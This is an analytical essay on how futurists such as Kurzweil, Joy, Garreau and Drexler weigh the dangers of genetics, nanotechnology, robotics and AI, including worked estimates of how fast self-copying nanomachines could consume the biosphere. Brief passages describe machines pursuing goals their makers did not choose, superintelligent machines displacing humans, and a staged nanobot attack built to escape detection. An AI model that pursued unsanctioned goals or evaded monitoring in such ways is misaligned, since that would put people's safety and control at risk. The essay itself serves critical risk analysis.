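# How futurist and Singularity writers assess the dangers of genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology

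## Singularity writing, its four technologies and the charge of neglect

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. Most writers who expect it think that greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or in people joined to machines, will drive it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, used the word in this sense in 1993, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the pace of change, which he expects to alter human existence irreversibly.

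The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it can mean a point, such as the Big Bang, at which the known laws break down. Kurzweil (2024) uses it as a metaphor in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, noting that exponential growth never becomes infinite. He says he chose the metaphor because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift. He expects the Singularity around 2045.

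A Singularity advocate thinks that the Singularity is likely and, if people guide it well, desirable. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, takes the power of the coming technologies as seriously as Kurzweil does but dreads it. The journalist Joel Garreau reports what both men expect and tries not to take a side. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubts that the Singularity will happen.

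Critics say that advocates neglect what these technologies could destroy. Advocates evidently see some danger, since anyone who says "if people guide it well" admits that people might guide it badly. The jacket of Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, calls the threats "considerable" and the author's outlook "radically optimistic". In a blurb for the same book, Joy recommends it but says he differs from Kurzweil on "the balance of promise and peril". Two people can agree on the list of dangers and still disagree about that balance, so the word "neglect" should be used carefully.

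### Genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology

Garreau calls the technologies GRIN, for genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Joy and Kurzweil use a nearly identical set, GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Garreau's extra letter covers computers and networks. Kurzweil has no separate letter for information because he finds it in all three technologies. The contents list of his book describes genetics as the intersection of information and biology, and nanotechnology as the intersection of information and the physical world. It subtitles robotics "Strong AI", his term for artificial intelligence at or above the human level.

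Each of the four technologies comes with a promise and a fear. Bradley's *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century* (2007) lists slower ageing and the regrowth of organs among the hopes for genetics; the fear is a microbe designed to kill everyone it infects. For robotics, *The Future of Human Nature*, the prologue to Garreau's book *Radical Evolution* (2005), describes a prototype exoskeleton that could let a soldier carry 180 pounds as if they were 4.4. The fear is that machines more intelligent than people, and just as autonomous, will replace humans. For nanotechnology, the hope is tiny medical robots that travel through the blood and eat cancer cells, and the fear is self-copying machines called replicators, which consume living matter without limit in the scenario known as gray goo.

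Information technology offers the clearest example of benefit and harm coming from the same object. In the Philippines in 2000 and 2001, crowds who alerted one another by mobile phone helped drive President Joseph Estrada from power. The technology analyst Howard Rheingold told Garreau that some early users of such equipment used it to support democracy, while others used it to coordinate terrorist attacks. Banning the phone would block both uses, and a similar difficulty arises in all four fields.

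The urgency of the debate comes from what Garreau calls The Curve, the exponential growth of technology. His model is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the complexity of the cheapest chips was doubling about every year, and the later form of the law says that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Garreau counts nearly thirty doublings so far, which would multiply the starting figure by several hundred million. Bradley, a biologist, counters that objective data for such growth exist only for information technology. If he is right, chips may advance on schedule while lethal microbes and replicators develop more slowly and much less predictably.

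Garreau also repeats a claim about how quickly the past stops being a guide. The last twenty years, some say, tell us about the next eight at best, and "by the same arithmetic" the last fifty tell us about the next fourteen. One can check this. Suppose that the rate of change doubles every T years. Adding up the change over each span, the last N years contain as much of it as the next M years when

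2^(M/T) = 2 − 2^(−N/T).

With a doubling time of ten years, the past twenty years match about the next eight, as claimed. But the past fifty years then match slightly less than the next ten, not fourteen, because the matching future period can never exceed the doubling time, however far back one looks. Matching fifty years to fourteen requires a doubling time of about fifteen years, and the past twenty years would then match the next ten, not eight. The two figures therefore do not come from the same steady doubling, and Garreau was right to hedge them with "some claim" and "some guess". Still, if change does accelerate, people have less time to notice a new danger and build a defence against it.

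Bradley also complains that Garreau interviewed few laboratory scientists, who know how long a modest discovery takes and how long clinical trials and federal approval take after that. He suspects that more of these interviews would have left readers of the book with less radical expectations. Bradley fairly limits his claim of special competence to genetic and cell-based technologies, and his argument carries less weight for software.

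### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

*Radical Evolution* is still a convenient guide to the dispute because Garreau, then a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post*, met most of its main participants. He sorts their views into three stories about the future.

In the Heaven Scenario, something far grander replaces present humanity within two generations, and disease, poverty and perhaps death disappear. Kurzweil is its chief spokesman. In the Hell Scenario, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years of 2005, or around 2030. Garreau's spokesman for this scenario is Joy, who had argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 for abandoning some lines of research. When Garreau restated the scheme some years later in Communications of the ACM, he shortened the period to 20 years.

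The Prevail Scenario is Lanier's. He named virtual reality and built the first company to sell equipment for it to research laboratories. In *Prevail*, the chapter on this scenario, Garreau reports that Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that wishing the technology away is unlikely to stop it, and with Joy that it could become deadly. Unlike both, Lanier sees no reason to infer that human affairs will follow a smooth curve, even if improvements in chips do. He expects uneven change, with reversals, and would measure progress by how well people connect with one another.

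Lanier also doubts that the machines would work reliably, because he thinks large programs grow so full of errors that a swarm of super-intelligent nanobots would run for only nanoseconds between crashes. Kurzweil replied that software does improve, with its value doubling about every six years. He cited his own company's speech recognition software, which cost $5,000 for a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985 and $50 for 100,000 words by the turn of the century. The price per word fell ten-thousandfold, halving roughly every fourteen months. That is far faster than the general rate he was defending, so the example is probably a favourable one. Lanier's joke also leaves out the harm a program can do as it crashes.

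Reviewers have tended to place Prevail in the middle. Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, calls it middle-of-the-road, and Bradley puts it somewhere between the other two. Garreau denies this outright. The disagreement comes from using two different scales. Prevail lies between Heaven and Hell on a scale from bliss to extinction. But Heaven and Hell belong together at the opposite end from Prevail if the scale measures whether human choices shape the outcome, because technology determines it in both.

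Scenario planners write several accounts of the future to expose hidden assumptions, then list signs that would suggest which account is coming true. Garreau says plainly that his scenarios are not predictions. The method does expose assumptions, such as the belief, shared by Kurzweil and Joy, that logic and data can reliably project human destiny. Garreau counters that belief with the example of Malthus's followers, who projected that industrial development would end in starvation and did not foresee obesity.

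The method does not yield likelihoods, and Garreau attaches none. He thinks it dangerous to rate scenarios by probability and then ignore the ones that seem remote, and he cites Pearl Harbor. This is a good reason to keep unlikely catastrophes on the list, but not to avoid estimating their probability. A government with one budget must decide how much to spend against engineered disease and how much against runaway machines, and it cannot make that choice using three scenarios without probabilities. A small probability of an enormous loss may justify a large effort, but judging whether it does requires a rough estimate of that probability.

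Events cannot easily refute Garreau's scenarios, because he expects the real future to combine them. His warning signs vary widely in usefulness. One sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, which could happen whether or not the Singularity ever occurs. One sign of Hell is that horrors are already destroying large parts of the human race, which would come too late to be much of a warning. The signs of Prevail are easier to use. They include researchers turning down money for work they consider too dangerous, and governments around the world holding back a technology as they held back from using nuclear weapons after 1945.

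The most useful published criticism of Garreau's scheme is *The future of humankind*, Nick Bostrom's (2005) review for Scientific American. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and has some sympathy for the subject, complained that Garreau had not distinguished the scenarios carefully enough. Because they also include a Curve Scenario and a Singularity Scenario, readers cannot tell whether all of them are separate possibilities. He also objected that the Hell Scenario groups together different kinds of fear. Joy fears direct threats to survival, such as bioterrorism, while Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics and appears in the same chapter, fears that the pursuit of technological mastery will erode human dignity.

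Bostrom is right. A writer might discuss dignity at length and never mention pathogens, and a reader who counted both as "Hell" would wrongly conclude that the writer had addressed the danger of pathogens.

Prevail also has a weakness. Garreau bases it on humanity's long record of muddling through, but any species able to look back on its record must have survived so far, so the record is weak evidence that we will keep doing so. He partly concedes this. In the later magazine piece he wonders why we detect no other life among billions of galaxies, and suggests that other intelligent species may have taken control of their own evolution and failed the test.

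### Four causes of harm

Garreau's later summary of the Hell scenario has the technologies falling into the hands of "madmen or fools". That phrase covers accidents caused by fools and attacks by madmen, who are usually imagined acting alone or in small groups. It leaves out governments that deliberately build weapons and machines that act on their own, pursuing goals nobody gave them.

Dangers can be sorted by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In an accident, nobody intends it: a microbe escapes from a laboratory, or replicators spread because of a design error. A state may intend harm as policy, with an army, a budget and legal cover. A small group or one person may intend it with far fewer resources, and the special fear about GNR is that easily obtained knowledge will let a few people do what once took a state. Finally, a machine may act on its own, using harmful means to pursue a goal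 that its makers did not choose or did not understand. Gray goo normally counts as an accident, since a replicator could consume everything without being able to plan. Some cases are mixed, such as a pathogen that leaks from a military programme, and an account of them should include both the accident and the state's role in making it possible.

The distinction matters because each danger needs different defences. Containment and testing reduce accidents. Treaties and deterrence are aimed at states and do little against a small group that has signed no treaty and is willing to die. Screening, policing and fast vaccines may stop such a group, but they would not correct the goals of a superhuman machine.

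States are the easiest of the four to overlook because they so often appear in this literature as customers. Garreau's prologue offers, as an example of human enhancement, US Defense Department research meant to let soldiers sprint for fifteen minutes on a single breath. In the chapter on Prevail, the military analyst John Arquilla imagines a commander who posts a list of targets with point values and lets units choose from those that remain. Garreau notes the "sober implications" and then moves on to a scene in a Washington nightclub.

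Some harms fit none of the four. Garreau imagines a law student whose classmates have bought better memories and no longer need sleep, while people too poor for such things fall further behind. The products work, people want them, and nobody attacks anyone. This worry is serious, but it belongs with Kass's concerns and does not support the charge that advocates neglect destruction.

### Four senses of neglect

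Someone who accuses a writer of neglecting a danger may mean that he left it out. This version of the charge is the easiest to test, because a single clear passage about the danger and its cause refutes it. Confirming the charge requires both the omission and some evidence that the danger was public knowledge when the author wrote, since a writer cannot neglect a danger nobody has thought of. The test should check each cause separately. An author may warn of terrorists with engineered viruses but never mention government weapons programmes, and a search for "virus" alone would not reveal that omission.

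A second accusation is that the writer gives the danger too little room. The chapter on promise and peril in Kurzweil's 2005 book fills 36 of roughly 490 pages, or about 7 per cent, but no one has shown what the right percentage would be. A better test is to compare the space given to different topics. An author who says that a technology could end human life, then spends longer on its uses in entertainment, has neglected the danger by his own estimate of the stakes. It also matters whether the danger affects the rest of the argument. Whatever its length, a chapter on catastrophe counts for more if the author changes his dates or his advice because of it than if every forecast outside it reads as though catastrophe had been ruled out.

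The charge may instead be that these writers neglect remedies. *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (The Kurzweil Library, 2003) quotes Kurzweil as saying that defensive technologies will grow along with the dangers and that "this is a race". A sceptic will ask who will build the defences, who will pay for them, and whether they will be ready before the weapons. The charge succeeds if an author proposes no remedy, or if his remedy arrives too late or depends on the technology it is meant to contain. A defence that has worked in a comparable case would count heavily against the charge, as would a sound argument that defenders have the advantage. Garreau is also open to this charge, since he admits that his Prevail scenario gives no path to its happy outcome, and that the mean-spirited may say it relies on "a very large miracle".

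Critics who use the charge in its last sense say that talk of distant dangers, above all extinction, draws attention and money away from harms that people suffer now. This is a claim about a book's effects, so reading the book cannot settle it. Confirming it would take evidence of displacement, such as a regulator dropping a present problem to study a remote one, funders moving their grants, or newspapers covering present harms less as they covered distant dangers more. The charge would look weak if attention to both rose together, or if those said to have lost money had never had it.

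This last complaint, that extinction already gets too much attention, also conflicts with the others. A writer can answer the charge of omission by writing more about extinction, and the charge of thin coverage by giving it half the book, but either change would strengthen the last complaint.

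## Eric Drexler, Robert Freitas and self-replicating nanomachines

Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to promote nanotechnology, also published its most famous warning, which makes the field an awkward first case for anyone who accuses futurists of leaving out dangers. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Drexler hoped that it would bring cheap goods, clean industry and the repair of diseased cells. The book also has a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", which is the source of the phrase "gray goo".

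### Assemblers and the power of copying

Drexler's basic machine is the assembler. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring the right parts together, but an assembler would hold a reactive molecule in a tiny arm and press it against the workpiece at a chosen spot. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle call this mechanosynthesis and explain that the arm's physical force could supply energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. They also correct the common exaggeration that assemblers could build anything; Drexler wrote that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". As evidence that molecular machines can build to order, he pointed to the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions in living cells to string amino acids into proteins.

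A single assembler would be nearly useless. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and an arm placing a million atoms per second would take more than a trillion years to assemble it. A million trillion arms would finish in under a minute. The obvious way to get that many is to have assemblers build more assemblers.

Drexler illustrates the growth with a replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every thousand seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which would produce 2^36, or about 69 billion, replicators, in agreement with his figure. He adds that the copies would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two. These times are also correct if one replicator has the mass of a billion hydrogen atoms, since the copies would then reach a ton after about 19 hours and the Earth's mass after about 39. Drexler notes that the chemicals in the bottle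 would run out long before then.

Gray goo could follow if the replicators could copy themselves outside the bottle. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s crowding out real ones, and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" spreading like pollen and reducing the biosphere to dust in days. Such replicators might be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". He thought a laboratory accident could start it. The name was meant jokingly, to make the point that replicators able to outcompete all other life might still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

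Although gray goo later became famous, it takes up only two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's 1986 book, which gives more room to deliberate use by states. Drexler argued that the first state with assemblers could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed, and that replicators could serve as programmable germs. He wrote that nanomachines and AI together could infiltrate, seize and govern a territory, whereas a bomb can only destroy. He also feared for a government's own citizens, because earlier tyrants needed workers, soldiers and police, but a ruler with machines for all three could discard the population. He did not estimate the probability of either an accident like gray goo or deliberate use by a state.

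### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Kurzweil's 2005 book turns Drexler's "matter of days" into a sum that any reader can check. Kurzweil puts the carbon in all living matter at 10^45 atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at 10^6. Converting everything would therefore take

10^45 / 10^6 = 10^39 nanobots.

A population that starts from one and keeps doubling reaches 10^39 after about 130 doublings, because 2^130 is about 1.4 × 10^39. At 100 seconds per doubling, this takes 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

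The 100-second copying time comes from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Drexler had designed, on paper, a molecular arm of four million atoms that could make about a million placements a second. Freitas estimated that a complete replicator with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms. One arm could place that many in 70 seconds, so 100 seconds is a reasonable round figure for a machine that works exactly as designed. Kurzweil applies this copying time to a nanobot with far fewer atoms, but this changes the total time by only about ten minutes.

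Kurzweil's carbon figure is much too high. That many carbon atoms would weigh 2 × 10^19 kilograms, about twice what Freitas lists for all the carbonate rock in the Earth's crust. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), estimated that living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon, or roughly 3 × 10^40 atoms, so Kurzweil's figure is too high by a factor of more than 30,000. Dividing the modern figure by 10^6 gives 3 × 10^34 nanobots, which takes about 114 doublings, or three hours and ten minutes. The correction shortens his estimate by less than half an hour because, as Kurzweil had correctly warned, the result is not very sensitive to these figures.

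The result is very sensitive to the copying time. Drexler estimated that a general-purpose molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, and at that rate 114 doublings take 32 hours. If each copy took a day, they would take nearly four months. Nobody has built such a machine, so the copying time that makes the result frightening has never been measured.

Even if the 100-second figure is right, three hours is a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that every replicator always has raw material within reach and never breaks. Freitas and Merkle point out that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies. They would also block each other's access to material. Only those near the edge of a solid mass could keep copying, so growth would then be much slower than doubling. The calculation also doesn't show whether or when anyone will build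 such a machine.

Kurzweil, however, expects the destruction to take weeks, because the nanobots would have to cross the planet and very small machines travel slowly.

Kurzweil then describes an attack that gets round this obstacle. In the first phase, the nanobots spread for several weeks while using only one carbon atom in every 10^15. In the second, they all start copying themselves in place. Multiplying each one by 10^15 takes about 50 doublings, or 83 minutes, which Kurzweil rounds to ninety. On the modern biomass figure, the carbon in the first-phase population would weigh about 550 grams, but nanobots spread evenly over the Earth would still number about 50,000 per square metre. The second phase would also give little warning, since only about a thousandth of the biomass would be gone with 17 minutes left.

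Kurzweil's first version could describe a malfunction. In his second, the machines have to wait for weeks and then start together, so somebody must have designed them to attack this way.

### Energy, heat and detection

Freitas wrote his paper in April 2000, soon after Joy's article in *Wired* had made the subject famous. He was then a research scientist at Zyvex, a company that hoped to develop molecular manufacturing, so he had a professional interest in the subject. He calls the danger "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. He sets aside the idea that replicators would eat the planet, because ordinary rock holds far too little energy to run them. Living matter would suit them better because it supplies both carbon and energy.

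Freitas thinks that the chemical energy in biomass may not be enough for the nanomachines to finish converting it into more machinery. A conversion that stalled halfway would still be a catastrophe. He estimates that the chemical work needs about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and that biomass yields about 10. Since biomass is about 23 per cent carbon, making a kilogram of nearly pure carbon machinery uses up more than four kilograms of living matter, which would yield about 43 megajoules. If each kilogram of machinery requires 100, that is less than half the energy needed. Freitas reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that diamond, the model for most designs, stores more energy than flesh or wood. Sunlight could make up the difference, but slowly, since a cloudless day brings each square metre of land at most a tenth of the energy stored in the life on it.

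Heat is the more important limit. Typical land holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre. Releasing all of it in three hours would produce around 9,000 watts per square metre, roughly nine times full midday sunshine. That heat would be impossible to miss and would impair the machines. Freitas's example is a molecular force sensor that misreads 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature, 3 per cent at 500 kelvin and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin.

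Slower replication would cause less warming. Freitas calculates that a conversion slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would take about 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice anything larger at once. An attacker who slowed the replicators to avoid detection would therefore give defenders more time.

Chemical shortages would slow copying further. The nanomachine designs of the time used 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2 per cent in living things. Waiting for enough sulphur could multiply the copying time by 19 to 41. Freitas expects a careful designer could get round most of the other shortages, and a determined designer would presumably look for a way round the sulphur shortage too.

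The cases in the table start from different assumptions, and each treats one limit at a time.

| Assumption | Time to convert the biosphere |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's carbon figure, 100-second copying | 3.6 hours |
| Modern carbon figure, 100-second copying | 3.2 hours |
| Modern carbon figure, 1,000-second copying | 32 hours |
| Modern carbon figure, 100-second copying slowed by lack of sulphur | 2.5 to 5.4 days |
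| Freitas: spread on the wind from one site at 10 metres per second | about 30 days |
| Freitas: warming held to about 4°C | about 20 months |

The 30-day minimum applies only to release from a single point. With 10,000 sites spread evenly around the world, the minimum falls to six hours, and with a million sites to 40 minutes. Freitas compares such a release to an aircraft scattering leaflets. Distance would slow an accident, which begins in one place, but would do little against an attacker with a fleet of aircraft.

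Freitas concludes that all the cases he examined "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring". A defence would also need someone to fund that monitoring every year, against a threat that may never appear, and someone to have a weapon that works against replicators. Kurzweil's two-phase attack scenario, published five years later, also seriously challenges the conclusion. In the first phase, half a kilogram of nearly idle machines would not warm the planet measurably, so monitors would have to find the machines themselves. Heat would reveal only the second phase, when there would be little time left to respond.

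Freitas was less worried about accidents. He thought that a machine able to eat every kind of living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design, and was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and even they digest only a few kinds of food under narrow conditions. The replicator he described would digest any living thing and copy itself about ten times as fast as those bacteria.

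The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubted that any machine could do both, because he suspected a basic trade-off between generality and speed. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he observes that a bacterium depends on the other organisms around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. Szabo argues by analogy with evolved life, and the analogy deserves some weight. Engineers sometimes outdo evolution, as with jets that fly faster than any animal, but a jet cannot feed itself or reproduce. If Szabo is right, the 100-second replication time is wrong, and a slower replicator would give a defender more time.

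In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities, and then listed his concerns. Two days later Finney discussed the case he found most interesting, an "aerovore" that would take carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour in the air. It could copy itself reasonably fast, but it would have to consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Most of the larger designs of the time also needed heavier atoms such as metals, and Finney thought it "pretty questionable" that anyone could do without them.

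### Guidelines and the broadcast architecture

The field's main response was to agree on designs that could not replicate uncontrollably. Drexler had discussed safeguards in his first book, and members of the Foresight Institute, which he founded with Christine Peterson, debated regulation throughout the 1990s. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing developed these ideas at a joint workshop, and Freitas and Merkle date the formal guidelines to 1999 and 2000.

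The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, designers should also avoid letting self-copying systems evolve, limit how far their devices can multiply, and make them traceable. Where possible, the guidelines would allow only responsible people who have agreed to the rules to develop molecular manufacturing. The institute has also proposed making replicators depend on materials that do not occur in nature, and separating factories from products so that the products cannot copy anything.

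Kurzweil accepts the central rule with two exceptions: probes sent to other planetary systems and, eventually, a nanotechnology immune system.

One way to follow the rule is Merkle's broadcast architecture. A living cell carries its own instructions in its DNA, so it can go on dividing wherever it finds food. Merkle's replicator would lack complete instructions and would receive them step by step from a central computer. If the operators stopped transmitting, copying would stop. A replicator that escaped from the factory would be harmless because it could not receive the next step.

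Engineers can apply the same idea to parts and power. Freitas and Merkle call this the vitamin architecture, after the nutrients an animal has to get from its food. They describe a system in which one robotic arm builds a second, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling, as in Drexler's bottle, until arms cover the available surface. But the arms need parts made by a separate process, electricity from outside and signals from a computer, none of which they could get in the wild. A system can therefore grow exponentially and still be safe, at least if its designer wants both.

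Kurzweil thinks such safeguards will probably prevent accidental releases, but that a determined opponent could defeat each of them. A replicator is supposed to discard its instructions after use, but an opponent could alter the design so that it keeps them and passes them on to its copies. If designers gave each replicator too little memory to hold the full code, the opponent could add more. Designers might also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but Kurzweil notes how easily people copied protected music files.

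A machine that lacks the abilities it needs to copy itself in the wild could do so by accident only if it gained several of them by chance at once, whereas an opponent can add them deliberately, one at a time, and test the result. An opponent who can build a replicator without safeguards doesn't need to break those on someone else's. The guideline restricting who gets the technology is therefore the most relevant to misuse, but it is also the hardest to enforce. The Foresight guidelines bind only those who agree to them. An opponent might also take over the central transmitter, which the broadcast architecture makes a more valuable target.

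### From accidents to misuse

By 2003 some researchers had concluded that manufacturing did not require free-roaming replicators. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a relatively large, self-contained and centrally controlled factory instead of swarms of tiny ones. They argued that people could use such a nanofactory widely without inherent danger.

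Phoenix and Drexler made the technical case the following year in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Drexler's more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), had already described desktop-sized factories, with conveyor belts between specialized machines fixed in place. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially. But none of its machinery could move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Free-roaming replicators would be more complicated and less efficient, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on building anything like them. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), Foresight Institute's press release about the paper, described the fear of gray goo as "overactive". Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term.

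Phoenix and Drexler thought that runaway replicators were possible but would be very difficult to build, and that people would have little reason to try. They expected other weapons made with the same technology to be easier to build and to attract more money, so they shifted the main concern to deliberate misuse and arms races.

Their point about motive is persuasive for states, because a government gains nothing from a weapon that would consume its own farms and citizens. It is less persuasive for a few people who want to kill everyone, including themselves. For now, such people would struggle with the long engineering effort that Freitas thought necessary, but that obstacle could disappear if the hard design work ever became a file that anyone could download.

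Kurzweil knew the argument for safe factories but did not think they would eliminate the danger. He expected self-copying nanobots to have extensive military uses, in addition to the defences and space probes he would exempt. If he is right, somebody will build replicators whether or not factories need them. Kurzweil and Drexler therefore disagreed about the danger as well as the remedy, and Kurzweil took gray goo more seriously than Drexler, who had named it.

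### Smalley's objection and the state of the field

All of this assumes that molecular assemblers can work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought they could not. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. That same month, Drexler (2001) predicted in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* that tiny robots would transform manufacturing and society.

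Smalley's first objection became known as the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms in a very small space, and a machine that controlled each one would need many tiny manipulators. These would not all fit, because they are made of atoms too. His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky. An atom that bonds to the manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not come off at the right moment.

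Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers for each atom. He said an assembler would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together without fingers. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley argued that if assemblers resemble enzymes, they need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon or most of the other things Drexler had promised. Drexler replied that he was describing a different chemistry, with mechanical positioning and no solvent. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together would be enough to make them react as intended.

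Smalley overstated his case about water. Zaks and Klibanov had reported in *Science* in 1984 that enzymes could work in organic liquids at 100°C. But this does not show that a machine can build diamond. The ribosome does not show it either, because it makes only one class of soft molecule, inside a cell that supplies all its parts. Smalley had shown that one version of the assembler would fail, but Drexler had shown that he meant a different version, and neither had an experiment that settled whether that one would work. The economist Robin Hanson later judged, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, that little in *Nanosystems* is "likely to be very wrong". His opinion is respectful but comes from outside chemistry, and a design can break no physical law and still be too hard for anyone to build.

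Someone who agrees with Smalley that gray goo is a fantasy cannot consistently criticize futurists for giving it too little attention. A futurist who expects molecular manufacturing to abolish poverty also cannot consistently use Smalley's argument to dismiss fears about replicators, because the argument would rule out that manufacturing too.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected that people would need to start deploying defences against dangerous nanotechnology in the late 2010s. No such need arose in those years. By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated the kind of assembler Drexler described, let alone one that could feed and copy itself outdoors. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects medical nanobots in the 2030s.

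Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used purely mechanical force to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. But at one atom a minute, placing the 70 million atoms of Freitas's replicator would take 133 years. Protein design, which Drexler proposed as a starting point in 1981, has advanced much further, and its leading practitioner, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But its products are soft molecules that living cells usually have to make. The nearest thing to a novel replicator may be the clumps of frog cells that Sam Kriegman and colleagues described in 2021, which swept loose cells into piles that became new clumps. The clumps reproduced for only a few generations and needed researchers to supply the loose cells, so they would have satisfied the Foresight guidelines.

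Reports of success in "nanotechnology" can mislead because the word has changed its meaning. In a conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler complained that the word now often refers to materials science that has little to do with his proposal, which he prefers to call "atomically precise manufacturing". For example, a sunscreen with very small particles counts as nanotechnology in the new sense, but it is not a step toward gray goo.

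Drexler's own attention has since moved. His more recent research concerns the risks of AI, as EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* records.

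## Bill Joy's warning and the dispute over giving up dangerous research

The idea of gray goo reached a mass audience through Joy's article in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and contributed to the Java programming language, so he was hard to dismiss as a Luddite. Kurzweil later cited a *New York Times* report that about ten thousand articles had discussed Joy's warning.

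Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his alarm to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Joy was more struck by Kurzweil's claim that people would soon become robots or merge with them, which Joy had always taken for science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating both the dangers and the probability of a bad outcome.

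The passage that troubled Joy most describes two ways people could lose out to intelligent machines. In one, people gradually hand over decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. He found a similar prospect in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live.

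Joy's warning, the best known about these technologies, began with a book by a Singularity advocate, Kurzweil, who had chosen to print Kaczynski's passage in it. Kurzweil was already addressing the dangers by 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) claims a part in bringing them to Joy's attention and adds that he often ends up defending Joy against people who think the technologies impossible.

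Joy and Kurzweil differed over how much weight to give the dangers. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is compatible with a risk of nearly one half. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent. Joy gives no period for either estimate. Leslie's covered the next five centuries, and 30 per cent spread evenly over that time is about 7 per cent per century.

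Joy's own experience shows how easily even a sympathetic expert can remember a technology's promise and forget the warnings about it. He read Drexler's first book in the mid-1980s and came away feeling calm about the future. In 1999, after a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, he reread it and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. In the meantime he had decided that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, which partly explains why he forgot.

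### Knowledge, copying and commerce

Joy gives three reasons for thinking that the GNR technologies are more dangerous than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first is that an attacker will need less to use them. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the 20th century tended to be large. Joy argues that the new technologies will need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He calls the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction and fears that it will give individuals a power that only states used to have.

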